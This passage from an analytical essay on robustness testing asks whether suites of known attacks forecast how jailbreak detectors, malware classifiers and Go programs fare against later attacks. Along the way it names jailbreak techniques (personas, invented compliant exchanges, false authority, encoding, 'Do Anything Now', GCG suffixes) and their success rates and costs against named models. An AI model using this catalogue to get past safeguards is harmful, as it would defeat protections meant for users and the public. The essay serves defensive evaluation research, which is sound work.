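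How much models differ in vulnerability also depends on the attack. Fable 5.1 was about 18 times as vulnerable as Fable 5 to a persuasive rewording, but less than twice as vulnerable to TAP. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may account for some of this. Much of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under TAP came from giving no reply at all to many prompts. Among the prompts the models did answer, TAP succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8.

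## Whether attacks that appear later resemble earlier ones

Many real attackers use whatever attacks are circulating, without first studying the defense. A suite of old attacks could predict well how a defense will do against these attackers if next year's attacks resemble this year's. The direct test is to freeze a defense on some date and score it only on attacks that appeared afterward.

### Why a random split is not enough

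A tester with one large collection of known attacks could instead shuffle it, train a defense on 90% and test on the rest. *Ten-fold cross-validation* repeats this ten times, holding out a different tenth each time. But attacks come in families of close variants, and shuffling spreads each family across the training and test sets.

Suppose a family has n variants. The chance that a variant in the test set has no relative in the training set is about

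$$0.1^{\,n-1}$$

which is 10% for a family of two and 1% for a family of three. In a large family, then, almost every test item has a close relative in the training set. In actual use, a family that first appears after the training date has none.

A related problem is that tests of malicious-prompt detectors can overstate how well they handle unfamiliar datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts using 18 datasets. They scored 8.0 to 16.5 points higher under cross-validation, which mixed prompts from all the datasets, than when each test dataset was kept out of training. (The score is the chance, in percent, that the classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one.) Another classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so a detector can do well partly by recognizing the source. Holding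 out whole datasets is a harder test than mixing them, but it doesn't test whether a detector works on later attacks, because the held-out dataset may be older than the others.

### Android malware from later years

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, ran the time-ordered test on malware. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious, and trained two published detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on the apps from 2014. They then tested both on the apps from 2015 and 2016. Their measure, F₁, combines precision P (the share of flagged apps that are malware) with recall R (the share of malware that the detector flags):

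$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| How they split the apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier malware | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Trained on earlier apps, tested on later ones | 0.58 | 0.32 |

If the attacks were exchangeable, the three rows would be about the same. They would differ somewhat anyway because each row uses different training apps, but these gaps are large and in the direction that drift would produce. Old malware is easier to detect because a detector that has seen one variant of a family will probably recognize the others.

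The random split ranked these two detectors correctly but badly overstated how well both would do. It was less useful for a third detector, a neural network that uses the same features as DREBIN. Cross-validation suggested that the two were about equally good. To compare them over time, Pendlebury and colleagues computed F₁ for each of the N months in the test and averaged it, using the area under the curve:

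$$\mathrm{AUT}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{F_1(k)+F_1(k+1)}{2}$$

Over 24 months, the neural network averaged 0.64 and DREBIN averaged 0.58, but DREBIN was ahead for the first few months. The better choice therefore depends on how long the detector will be used without retraining.

Splitting by date gives a realistic score only if the harmless and malicious apps come from the same period and the proportion of malware is realistic. If the periods differ, a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by looking for recently introduced Android functions. When the periods didn't match, F₁ was 0.77 for DREBIN and 0.65 for MaMaDroid. With 90% malware in both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 on later apps, only 0.01 more than a detector that flagged every app would have scored.

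The malware's writers were not responding to the detectors in the test, because Pendlebury and colleagues trained those detectors afterward, on old data, though some writers were surely trying to evade other detectors. The drop from 0.91 to 0.58 therefore reflects ordinary changes in apps and malware, and an attacker who studied DREBIN itself could cause a larger drop. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the work, found that even repeatedly retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

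### Jailbreaks over ten months of 2023

Jailbreaks changed much less. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector on one month of prompts and tested it on the next nine. The dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. With the detector set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% by the final month.

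The harmless prompts come from real conversations, but most of the jailbreaks, about 3,000, are simulated attacks based on JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them. Piet and colleagues drew ten a day, half the time favoring jailbreaks with many votes, as a novice might, and half the time favoring those gaining votes quickly. They then attached a harmful request to each. The simulated attacks use only 76 jailbreak templates, about 39 prompts per template, so a random split would put nearly every template on both sides. With so few templates, a single popular one that the detector failed to recognize could account for much of the rise in misses.

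The dates are approximate too. Piet and colleagues date each template's appearance to the day it had the most votes, but people may have used it earlier. According to *Do Anything Now* (2023), jailbreaks usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. Some Discord users asked others not to share their prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. A dataset built from public websites would miss jailbreaks that stayed private, which defenders may have had the least chance to learn from.

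Retraining the detector every week restored nearly all of the lost performance, without anyone having to label the new prompts. Piet and colleagues had the detector label each week's prompts itself, then added them to the training data as if the labels were correct. Over the whole period, this caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at the 0.1% false-alarm rate, the same as retraining with correct labels. A detector that was never retrained caught 95.8%. The method worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for each week's detector to label the next week's prompts correctly.

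The method needs a good start, however. This table gives detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%.

| Weekly retraining | One week of labeled data to start | One month of labeled data to start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 96.9% |
| With the detector's own labels | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| With correct labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |

When the detector started with one week of labels and retrained monthly instead of weekly, it caught 95.6%, practically no better than never retraining.

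The retrained detector did much worse against GCG and AutoDAN, two kinds of automated attack that were missing from the data. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to a prompt. The detector caught 14% of the GCG prompts that got a harmful answer from a test model, and for AutoDAN it caught 10%. Piet and colleagues had left such attacks out because they were rarer than handwritten jailbreaks and took more expertise. A time-ordered test therefore predicts robustness only to the kind of attacker whose attacks are in the data. If attackers had switched to GCG in January 2024, the 99.7% would have been a very poor guide to the detector's performance.

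A different method caught more of these unfamiliar attacks by testing what a prompt does instead of how it looks. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system replaces the harmful request in the prompt with each of ten others in turn. If the model's answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the rest of the prompt is probably a jailbreak. This method caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts. It was less accurate than the retrained detector on the ordinary jailbreaks.

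Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. The people who wrote the jailbreaks were responding instead to the safety training of the chatbots they were using, which improved as companies trained their models on known jailbreaks. The study is good evidence that popular handwritten jailbreaks changed slowly in 2023, but it doesn't show how quickly they would change if attackers were trying to evade the detector.

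### New attacks made from old parts

One explanation for slow change is that people who invent jailbreaks mostly rearrange familiar tricks. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) argues that new jailbreaks largely recombine skills found in earlier ones, and collects these skills in a dictionary. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also describes jailbreaks as combinations of basic techniques, such as giving the model a persona, inventing earlier exchanges in which the model complied, appealing to false authority and encoding the request. Combining two or more techniques makes a composite, and filling in the details, such as which encoding to use, makes a variant that a tester can run.

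Attackers often combine techniques. In the conversations examined by *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), role play was the most frequent component of combined attacks and appeared 331 times. "Do Anything Now" prompts, which combine a fictional frame with conflicting instructions, succeeded in 7 of 22 uses (32%), compared with 15% for fictional scenarios and impersonation as a whole and 12% for attacks based on conflicting goals. The combination may well be more effective than its components usually are, but with only 22 uses, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 53%.

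In general, a skill dictionary represents each known technique as a list of numbers d<sub>k</sub>, and describes a new attack a as a weighted sum of a few of them. The share of the new attack that the old skills explain is then

$$1-\frac{\big\|a-\sum_k w_k d_k\big\|^2}{\|a\|^2}$$

where most of the weights w<sub>k</sub> are zero. To test the claim over time, a researcher would build the dictionary only from attacks published before some date and use it to describe later ones.

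A high share would need careful interpretation. Adding entries to a dictionary never makes its best description of an attack worse, so a larger dictionary can explain more even if some of its entries are meaningless. The share also depends on how broadly the skills are defined. If "role play" counts as a single skill, it covers thousands of prompts that have little else in common. A useful control would measure how well a dictionary of the same size, built from ordinary prompts, describes the same attacks.

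Even if a new attack can be described perfectly as a combination of known techniques, a defense trained on those techniques separately may not stop it. An attacker can combine 20 techniques, two or three at a time, in 1,330 ways, and a defense that stops each technique alone could still fail against many of the combinations. Similarly, Tramèr and Boneh trained an image classifier against both pixel noise and rotations, and it lost almost ten points of accuracy when the attacker combined weaker versions of the two.

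A language model may also treat two jailbreaks differently when a person would put them in the same category. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) took ten successful attacks and trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on nine at a time. Their average accuracy on the tenth attack was typically below 70%, and they often did worse than guessing, though they did consistently better on a version of Mistral without safety training. The paper concludes that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt, and its results are evidence against a simple set of features that all jailbreaks share. However, the paper held out attacks by type, not by date.

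### The same code fragments in new combinations

Researchers can test recombination more precisely with malware, because they can list every part the attacker can use. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) attacked seven Android malware detectors by inserting pieces of code from harmless apps into malware. The pieces add features that make the malware look harmless without changing what it does. The researchers had 3,143 pieces that changed at least one feature the detectors used.

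McFadden and colleagues compared two ways of choosing pieces of code. An older attack called APG adds whichever piece helps most at each step. REPLICANT uses reinforcement learning to train a general strategy that it can apply to malware it hasn't seen. They hardened the detectors against each attack in turn, with 15 rounds of attack and retraining, and then tested the hardened detectors against both attacks. Every attacker had full access to the detector and the same collection of code. The table gives average attack success rates on malware from the two years after the training period.

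| Detectors hardened against | Attacked with APG | Attacked with REPLICANT |
|---|---|---|
| APG | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| REPLICANT | 16.3% | 9.9% |

In the top row, an attack built from known parts defeats a defense. After training against APG, one of the detectors, a random forest, let through only 7.8% of APG's attacks but 77.4% of attacks by REPLICANT, which used the same pieces of code. APG tends to pick the same few pieces, so training against it leaves out most combinations.

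The bottom row gives more support to the recombination view. REPLICANT tries many combinations while learning, and training on all of them also protected the detectors fairly well against APG, which was not used in training. Knowing the parts can therefore help a designer who trains on a wide variety of combinations. But the protection was uneven, and APG still succeeded 51.2% of the time against one of the seven detectors.

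To test attacks that use new code, McFadden and colleagues then hardened the detectors with only half of the code pieces and gave the attacker the other half in five steps. REPLICANT's success rate rose from 8.7% to 91.3% against detectors hardened with its own attacks, and from 49.5% to 96.1% against those hardened with APG. Hardening with REPLICANT's attacks remained the better defense at every step, but its lead shrank from about 41 percentage points to 5. A test with the original pieces would have correctly predicted which defense was better, but it would have greatly underestimated how often attacks with the new pieces succeeded.

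The attacker responded to the defense throughout this experiment. But the researchers didn't split the code by date, so the result shows how much damage new capabilities can do, not how fast real malware authors acquire them.

Another experiment in the same paper separates ordinary change from deliberate evasion. The researchers trained REPLICANT attackers once, then used them on malware from successively later months. They left some detectors unchanged and updated others each month, using human labels for the 400 apps each detector classified with the least confidence. The table gives F₁ on unmodified apps and the success rate of an attacker with full access, both averaged over three years.

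| Detector | F₁ on later apps | Success of the unchanged attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 0.267 | 99.9% |
| Updated monthly | 0.498 | 98.2% |
| Hardened once | 0.295 | 0.1% |
| Hardened once, then updated monthly | 0.479 | 19.4% |
| Updated and hardened again monthly | 0.490 | 0.6% |

Monthly updates recovered much of the performance that the detectors had lost as apps changed, but gave almost no protection against evasion. Hardening protected against evasion but did little to recover the lost performance. Updates also undid part of the hardening unless the researchers added new attacks to the training data. So if retraining restores a detector's score on recent malware, its operator can't conclude that the detector also resists evasion.

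The 0.1% in the third row was measured against a static attacker. A new REPLICANT attacker, trained against the hardened detectors using the same pieces of code, succeeded 9.9% of the time, which is the figure in the earlier table.

### Go programs that trained against a known attack

The board game Go is a good place to test whether resemblance is enough, because a person can judge how similar two winning attacks are. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a simple way to beat it. The opponent gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group. KataGo misjudges how vulnerable the ring is, and the opponent captures it. This *cyclic attack* won 97% of games against an undefended KataGo network from 2022. One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, learned to do it without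 a computer.

KataGo's developer began training the program on cyclic positions in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the defended versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained new opponents through repeated games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponents could look up how it would respond to any position but could not see its parameters.

After the training, the original attacker never beat the defended program. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further against the defended program, its win rate went from 0% back up to 92%. This took 8% of the compute that had gone into the defense, and the attacker changed its strategy only slightly.

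They also tried a more thorough defense, in which they started with the undefended program and the original cyclic attacker, trained the program to beat the attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the improved program, and repeated this for nine rounds. In a third approach, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, to see whether the weakness came from the network's design. The table gives results for several of the opponents. "Search" is the number of steps the program uses to look ahead before each move, and more search makes it stronger.

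| Go program | Opponent | Search | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
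| After nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Only the gift attack was a new kind of strategy. It gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, then uses the rule against repeating positions to stop KataGo from recapturing. The other successful attacks in the table all use a ring and differ in details such as its size and the shape of the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues consider these differences subtle to a human, who can defend against one version about as easily as another. A dictionary with a single entry for "capture a ring of stones" would explain nearly all of these later attacks, but the defenses still lost to them.

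A suite of earlier attackers would have overstated the program's robustness. With a moderate amount of search, the program that went through nine rounds won the great majority of its games against the nine attackers it had trained against (the original and those from the first eight rounds). But the attacker from the ninth round then won 42% of games against it, even when the program searched very deeply. Attackers and programs could both usually beat opponents from earlier rounds, so later opponents in this contest were not a random sample from the same pool as earlier ones.

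Tseng and colleagues trained all of the new Go opponents solely to beat the defended program. Piet and colleagues found slow change among jailbreaks, but the people writing those jailbreaks were not trying to beat the detector. The two results therefore don't conflict, and in both cases later attacks resembled earlier ones.

The defenses did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games when the program used 512 steps of search but 4% at 4,096 steps, and further training had stopped helping it. Letting the program search longer therefore protects well against that attacker, but the attacker from the ninth round shows that this isn't a general solution.

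Tseng and colleagues found that training against any one fixed attack takes little compute, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. The obstacle is producing that collection, because over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to beat them.

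## What a held-out suite can establish and how to test its forecasts

Testing the Go program that trained for nine rounds against a suite of old attackers would have overstated its robustness, but if it had lost to them, it would clearly have been weak. Tests on known attacks are generally better at exposing a bad defense than at confirming a good one. This suggests a view between the optimistic and deflationary ones, that a suite can refute a claim of robustness but can't confirm it.

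### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the designer has to show that no attack within the threat model works. One working attack disproves that claim, but passing a suite shows only that its attacks failed at the settings tested. This is why they consider resistance to non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

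As before, m<sub>S</sub> is the measured accuracy under a suite's changes and w<sub>S</sub> is the true worst case. Let w<sub>T</sub> now be the worst case when the attacker may use other changes as well. Extra freedom never hurts him, so

$$w_T\;\le\;w_S\;\le\;m_S$$

Accuracy on a held-out suite is an upper bound on accuracy against an attacker who can use every attack in the suite and others. If the suite measures 10%, accuracy against that attacker is at most 10%, but a measured 90% could fall to 85% or to zero. A certificate gives a lower bound, but only inside its own perturbation set. A failure is weak evidence about attackers who can't use the attack that caused it. For example, ConvNeXt-V2-large failed completely under small ℓ∞ changes but not under warps.

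A failure is also genuine only if the attack stays within the threat model and is scored correctly. The threat model must be precise enough that an experiment could contradict the claim. Nasr and colleagues warn that the models used to judge whether an answer is harmful can be fooled, and they checked their successful attacks by hand.

The value of a pass depends on how likely the test was to expose a weak defense. Suppose that 10% of new defenses are robust (in the three studies of image defenses, 2 of 32 held up) and that robust defenses always pass. If the test exposes a weak defense with probability q, then

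$$P(\text{robust}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\,(1-q)}$$

| Chance that the test exposes a weak defense | Chance that a defense which passes is robust |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 92% |

A pass is therefore weak evidence unless the tester can show that q is high.

### Screening out weak defenses

A fixed suite that takes little effort to run is still useful for finding defenses that aren't worth testing further. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, used one this way on four leading language models. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the testers combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones per model. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on over three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons.

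| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The results settle the question for Grok and Gemini. Even the $58 figure may understate the problem, since *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a cost of $24 in Grok's weakest field.

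A result of zero successes is harder to interpret. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the 95% upper bound on the share that work is about 0.3%, but that bound applies only to combinations drawn from the same list in the same way. FAR.AI left out more complex "dynamic" attacks and acknowledges that a pass doesn't certify a model as secure. Franco's tests with TAP did get harmful answers from Fable 5 on a small share of requests, though this is far from a universal jailbreak.

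### Checking that an attack can find planted failures

A tester can estimate q by hiding known failures in a defense and checking whether the attack finds them. Carlini and colleagues suggested trying new attacks on deliberately broken models, and Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed a systematic way to do it:

1. Take a clean photograph and make random altered versions of it, some well inside the permitted range of change and some at its edge.
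2. Keep the defended network except for its last layer, and train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart.
3. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every version at the edge is now an adversarial example, because the network puts it in a different class from the original. If not, skip the photograph.
4. Run the designers' original attack on the modified network and record whether it finds an adversarial example.

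An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of the photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defenses. All 13 evaluations had overstated robustness, and 11 failed the test. With so few cases, the test's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 98%.

In one case, the original attack found the planted failures only 4% of the time. The designers' code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected this and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted failure, and the defense's accuracy fell from a reported 60.15% to 1% or less. Another defense used a detector, but its designers did not try to evade it in their attack. An attack designed to evade the detector as well cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

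The two flawed evaluations that passed show what the test can miss. In one, the attack pushed images away from the network's predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the network's existing mistakes. The test missed this bug because the modified network makes no mistakes on clean photographs. In the other, the planted failures were so easy to find that random noise succeeded more than 75% of the time. Testers should therefore report the success rate of random noise. A test that is too hard can reject effective attacks. Four of the improved attacks, including two taken from AutoAttack, scored below 95% even though they had broken their defenses.

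The planted failures all lie inside the perturbation set that the attack searches. Finding them is evidence that the search works, but not that the defense resists a new family of changes. Testers could adapt the method to a diverse suite by planting failures at the edge of the range allowed for snow or warps. This would help show how much of DINOv2's leading score on ImageNet-UA came from weak attack searches.

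### Secret and renewed attacks

Designers can't tune a defense to attacks they haven't seen, so a testing body could keep its suite secret or replace it regularly. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) discusses renewal for a different kind of test, benchmarks of how well AI agents find software vulnerabilities, which go stale because people publish the answers and new kinds of vulnerability appear. Earlier, researchers used some intrusion detection datasets for over a decade, though the datasets had become obsolete within two years.

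Abdelnabi and colleagues think a security benchmark should work like a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people's purchases change. The benchmark's organizers could hold new rounds every few months, generate fresh tasks automatically, or test agents on live systems. Live tests can do damage and are hard to repeat, and automatically generated tasks may share the blind spots of the model that wrote them. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest combining a stable set of tasks, for comparisons over time, with a set that changes, but they offer no evidence on whether renewing tasks improves forecasts. An attack suite could also combine a stable set with a changing one.

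Carlini and colleagues say that a secret used by a defense should be easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries. A secret suite can meet the first condition if someone keeps writing new attacks, but every score the testers return reveals a little about the suite. If a designer submits ten equally robust versions of a defense, and chance moves each score independently with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best score will be about 6 points too high on average. Limiting the number of submissions reduces this error.

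### Independent attackers

Test attacks are still static even when they are kept secret or renewed. An adaptive test needs somebody to study the defense, and designers are often poor at breaking their own work. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve language-model defenses, most of which they had not designed, and those attacks are the best argument for outside testing.

Outsiders who test a defense can spend most of their time getting it to run. Carlini and colleagues report that when researchers re-examined the ICLR 2018 image defenses, rebuilding them took five times as long as evaluating them. They recommend that designers release their code and the exact trained model. Nasr and colleagues want companies to give human attackers the details of every defense in the system. They also advise designers to try to break their own defenses by hand, because designers know best where the weaknesses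 are.

Independent testing is expensive, and its results depend on who does it, since people can succeed where an automated search fails. Nasr and colleagues argue that even a thorough evaluation can establish only that it failed to break the defense.

### Measuring the effort needed to break a system

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. A pass-or-fail result would not distinguish between them, so AISI also records how long the jailbreaks take to find. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. Getting the first to answer questions about biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. The second required a new attack and took over 7 hours, roughly 40 times as much effort.

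The improvement doesn't extend to every kind of misuse. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. In 2026 his team at AISI needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Buyers also can't judge a model's safeguards by its capability. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that scores on a general science test predicted robustness with an R² of only 0.097. AISI thinks robustness depends mainly on how much work a company puts into its defenses.

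Attack effort is more relevant to a defender than a suite score, because an attacker may give up if an attack takes more effort than it is worth. But the estimates are rough. If the time to find a first jailbreak is exponentially distributed and each model was measured once, the 95% interval for the true ratio behind AISI's 40-fold difference runs from about 1 to about 1,600. This calculation is original and ignores AISI's other evidence, such as that a public attack was enough for the first model. Testing each system with several independent teams would narrow the interval a great deal.

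The measured effort is also that of the *first* attacker. Once he publishes a universal jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes and use it until the company blocks it.

Effort estimates go out of date as attackers get better tools. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with hardened defenses, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all twelve of its attempts, at a median cost of $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) cautions against generalizing to real companies, because there were no human defenders and a misconfigured router let the model reach protected services too easily. Even so, a forecast of the network's security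 based on the older model would have been badly wrong.

### Fast repair

Another approach is to accept that some attacks will succeed and fix the defense quickly afterward. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six jailbreak strategies. Its best method starts with one successful prompt from each strategy. A language model writes up to 1,000 similar prompts per strategy that ask for other harmful things, and the designers use these and harmless prompts to retrain a filter that screens the defended model's inputs.

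Averaged over three models, this cut the success rate of the observed strategies by a factor of more than 240. For variants that the filter hadn't seen, such as Morse code when it had seen other ciphers, the factor was more than 15. The average success rate over both groups was about 1.3% with the extra prompts and 12% without them.

Peng and colleagues chose the variants themselves, so this is a static test of the repaired filter. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method might design attacks to exploit it. In Go, attackers needed relatively little further training to beat a program that had learned to resist them.

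Speed matters as well as the quality of the repair. Suppose new working jailbreaks appear at random, an average of λ per day, and each stays open for D days. The chance that at least one is open at a given moment is

$$1-e^{-\lambda D}$$

With one new jailbreak a month, this is about 3% if repairs take a day, 21% if a week and 63% if a month. D includes the time before the company notices the attack. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Peng and colleagues point out that repair comes too late if a single harmful answer can cause great damage. A company also can't patch copies of an open-weight model that other people are already running.

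Later systems automate more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that looks for unfamiliar prompts and learns from them. After its updates, it had a median F₁ of 85% on familiar prompts, compared with 80% for the best alternative, so learning new attacks didn't ruin its performance on old ones. The filter in *DARWIN* (2026) trains continuously against an attacker that also keeps learning. It caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content, but the test used nine existing benchmarks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) comes closer to testing a filter on future attacks, because it follows one in commercial use through six rounds of updates and tests it on six threats that surfaced during that period.

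### A study that would measure predictive value

None of the studies cited so far recorded suite scores for a group of defenses and then commissioned new attacks to see whether the scores had predicted the results. Nasr and colleagues came closest, but they worked backward from published claims and used different benchmarks for different defenses, so their results can't establish whether the original scores predicted the ranking. A forward-looking study could work as follows:

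1. The organizers collect a group of defenses for one task, freeze them and run the same suite on all of them, with planted failures to check each attack. They publish the scores and their forecasts.
2. Teams who haven't seen the scores write new attack families, preferably on different templates from the suite's. Every defense faces every new family.
3. Other teams get full access to the defenses and a fixed budget of time and computing power to build an adaptive attack on each. The organizers assign the defenses at random, so that the most skilled attackers don't all choose the same targets.
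4. The organizers publish every result, including the attacks that failed.

They would analyze the new families and the adaptive attacks separately. They would test levels by comparing each defense's suite accuracy with its later accuracy, and rankings by correlating the two across defenses. They would test whether the suite gives a floor by counting the defenses whose later accuracy fell below their lowest suite score. With eight old families and eight new ones, exchangeability implies that a new family should be the most damaging for about half of the defenses. A much higher share would be evidence against exchangeability, though not conclusive, because the defenses may share weaknesses.

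If the optimistic view is right, average accuracy on the new families should be close to the suite average. If the deflationary view is right, scores should carry over poorly to families built on a different template. If the security view is right, suite scores may still predict accuracy on new families well, but adaptive attacks should push some high-scoring defenses far below their suite scores.

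A standard formula gives the number of defenses needed to detect a correlation ρ. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the two-sided 5% level,

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}\rho}\right)^2+3$$

| True correlation | Share of variation it explains | Defenses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 85 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 29 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 14 |

Twenty-nine defenses are enough to detect a correlation of 0.5, but not to estimate it precisely. If the observed correlation were 0.5, the 95% interval would run from 0.16 to 0.73. Narrowing the interval to about 0.1 either way would take around 220 defenses.

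The choice of defenses matters as much as their number. In the comparison of older and newer ImageNet-UA attacks, most of the predictive power came from weak models. Suppose the correlation between suite scores and robustness to new attacks is 0.5 across all defenses, but a buyer considers only good ones, whose suite scores have half the spread. If the relation is otherwise the same, the correlation among the good ones is about 0.28, and detecting it takes about 100 defenses. Near-copies of one design would add little evidence, since they would probably succeed or fail together.

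Testing more defenses doesn't make up for testing too few attack families. A study of 100 defenses and one new attack family would measure how well the suite predicts robustness to that family, but it would be weak evidence about other new families.

The adaptive attacks would take the most time. At 100 hours per defense, 29 defenses would take 2,900 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work for one person. The new families would take much less time per defense, because each team would write an attack once and the organizers could run it on every defense.
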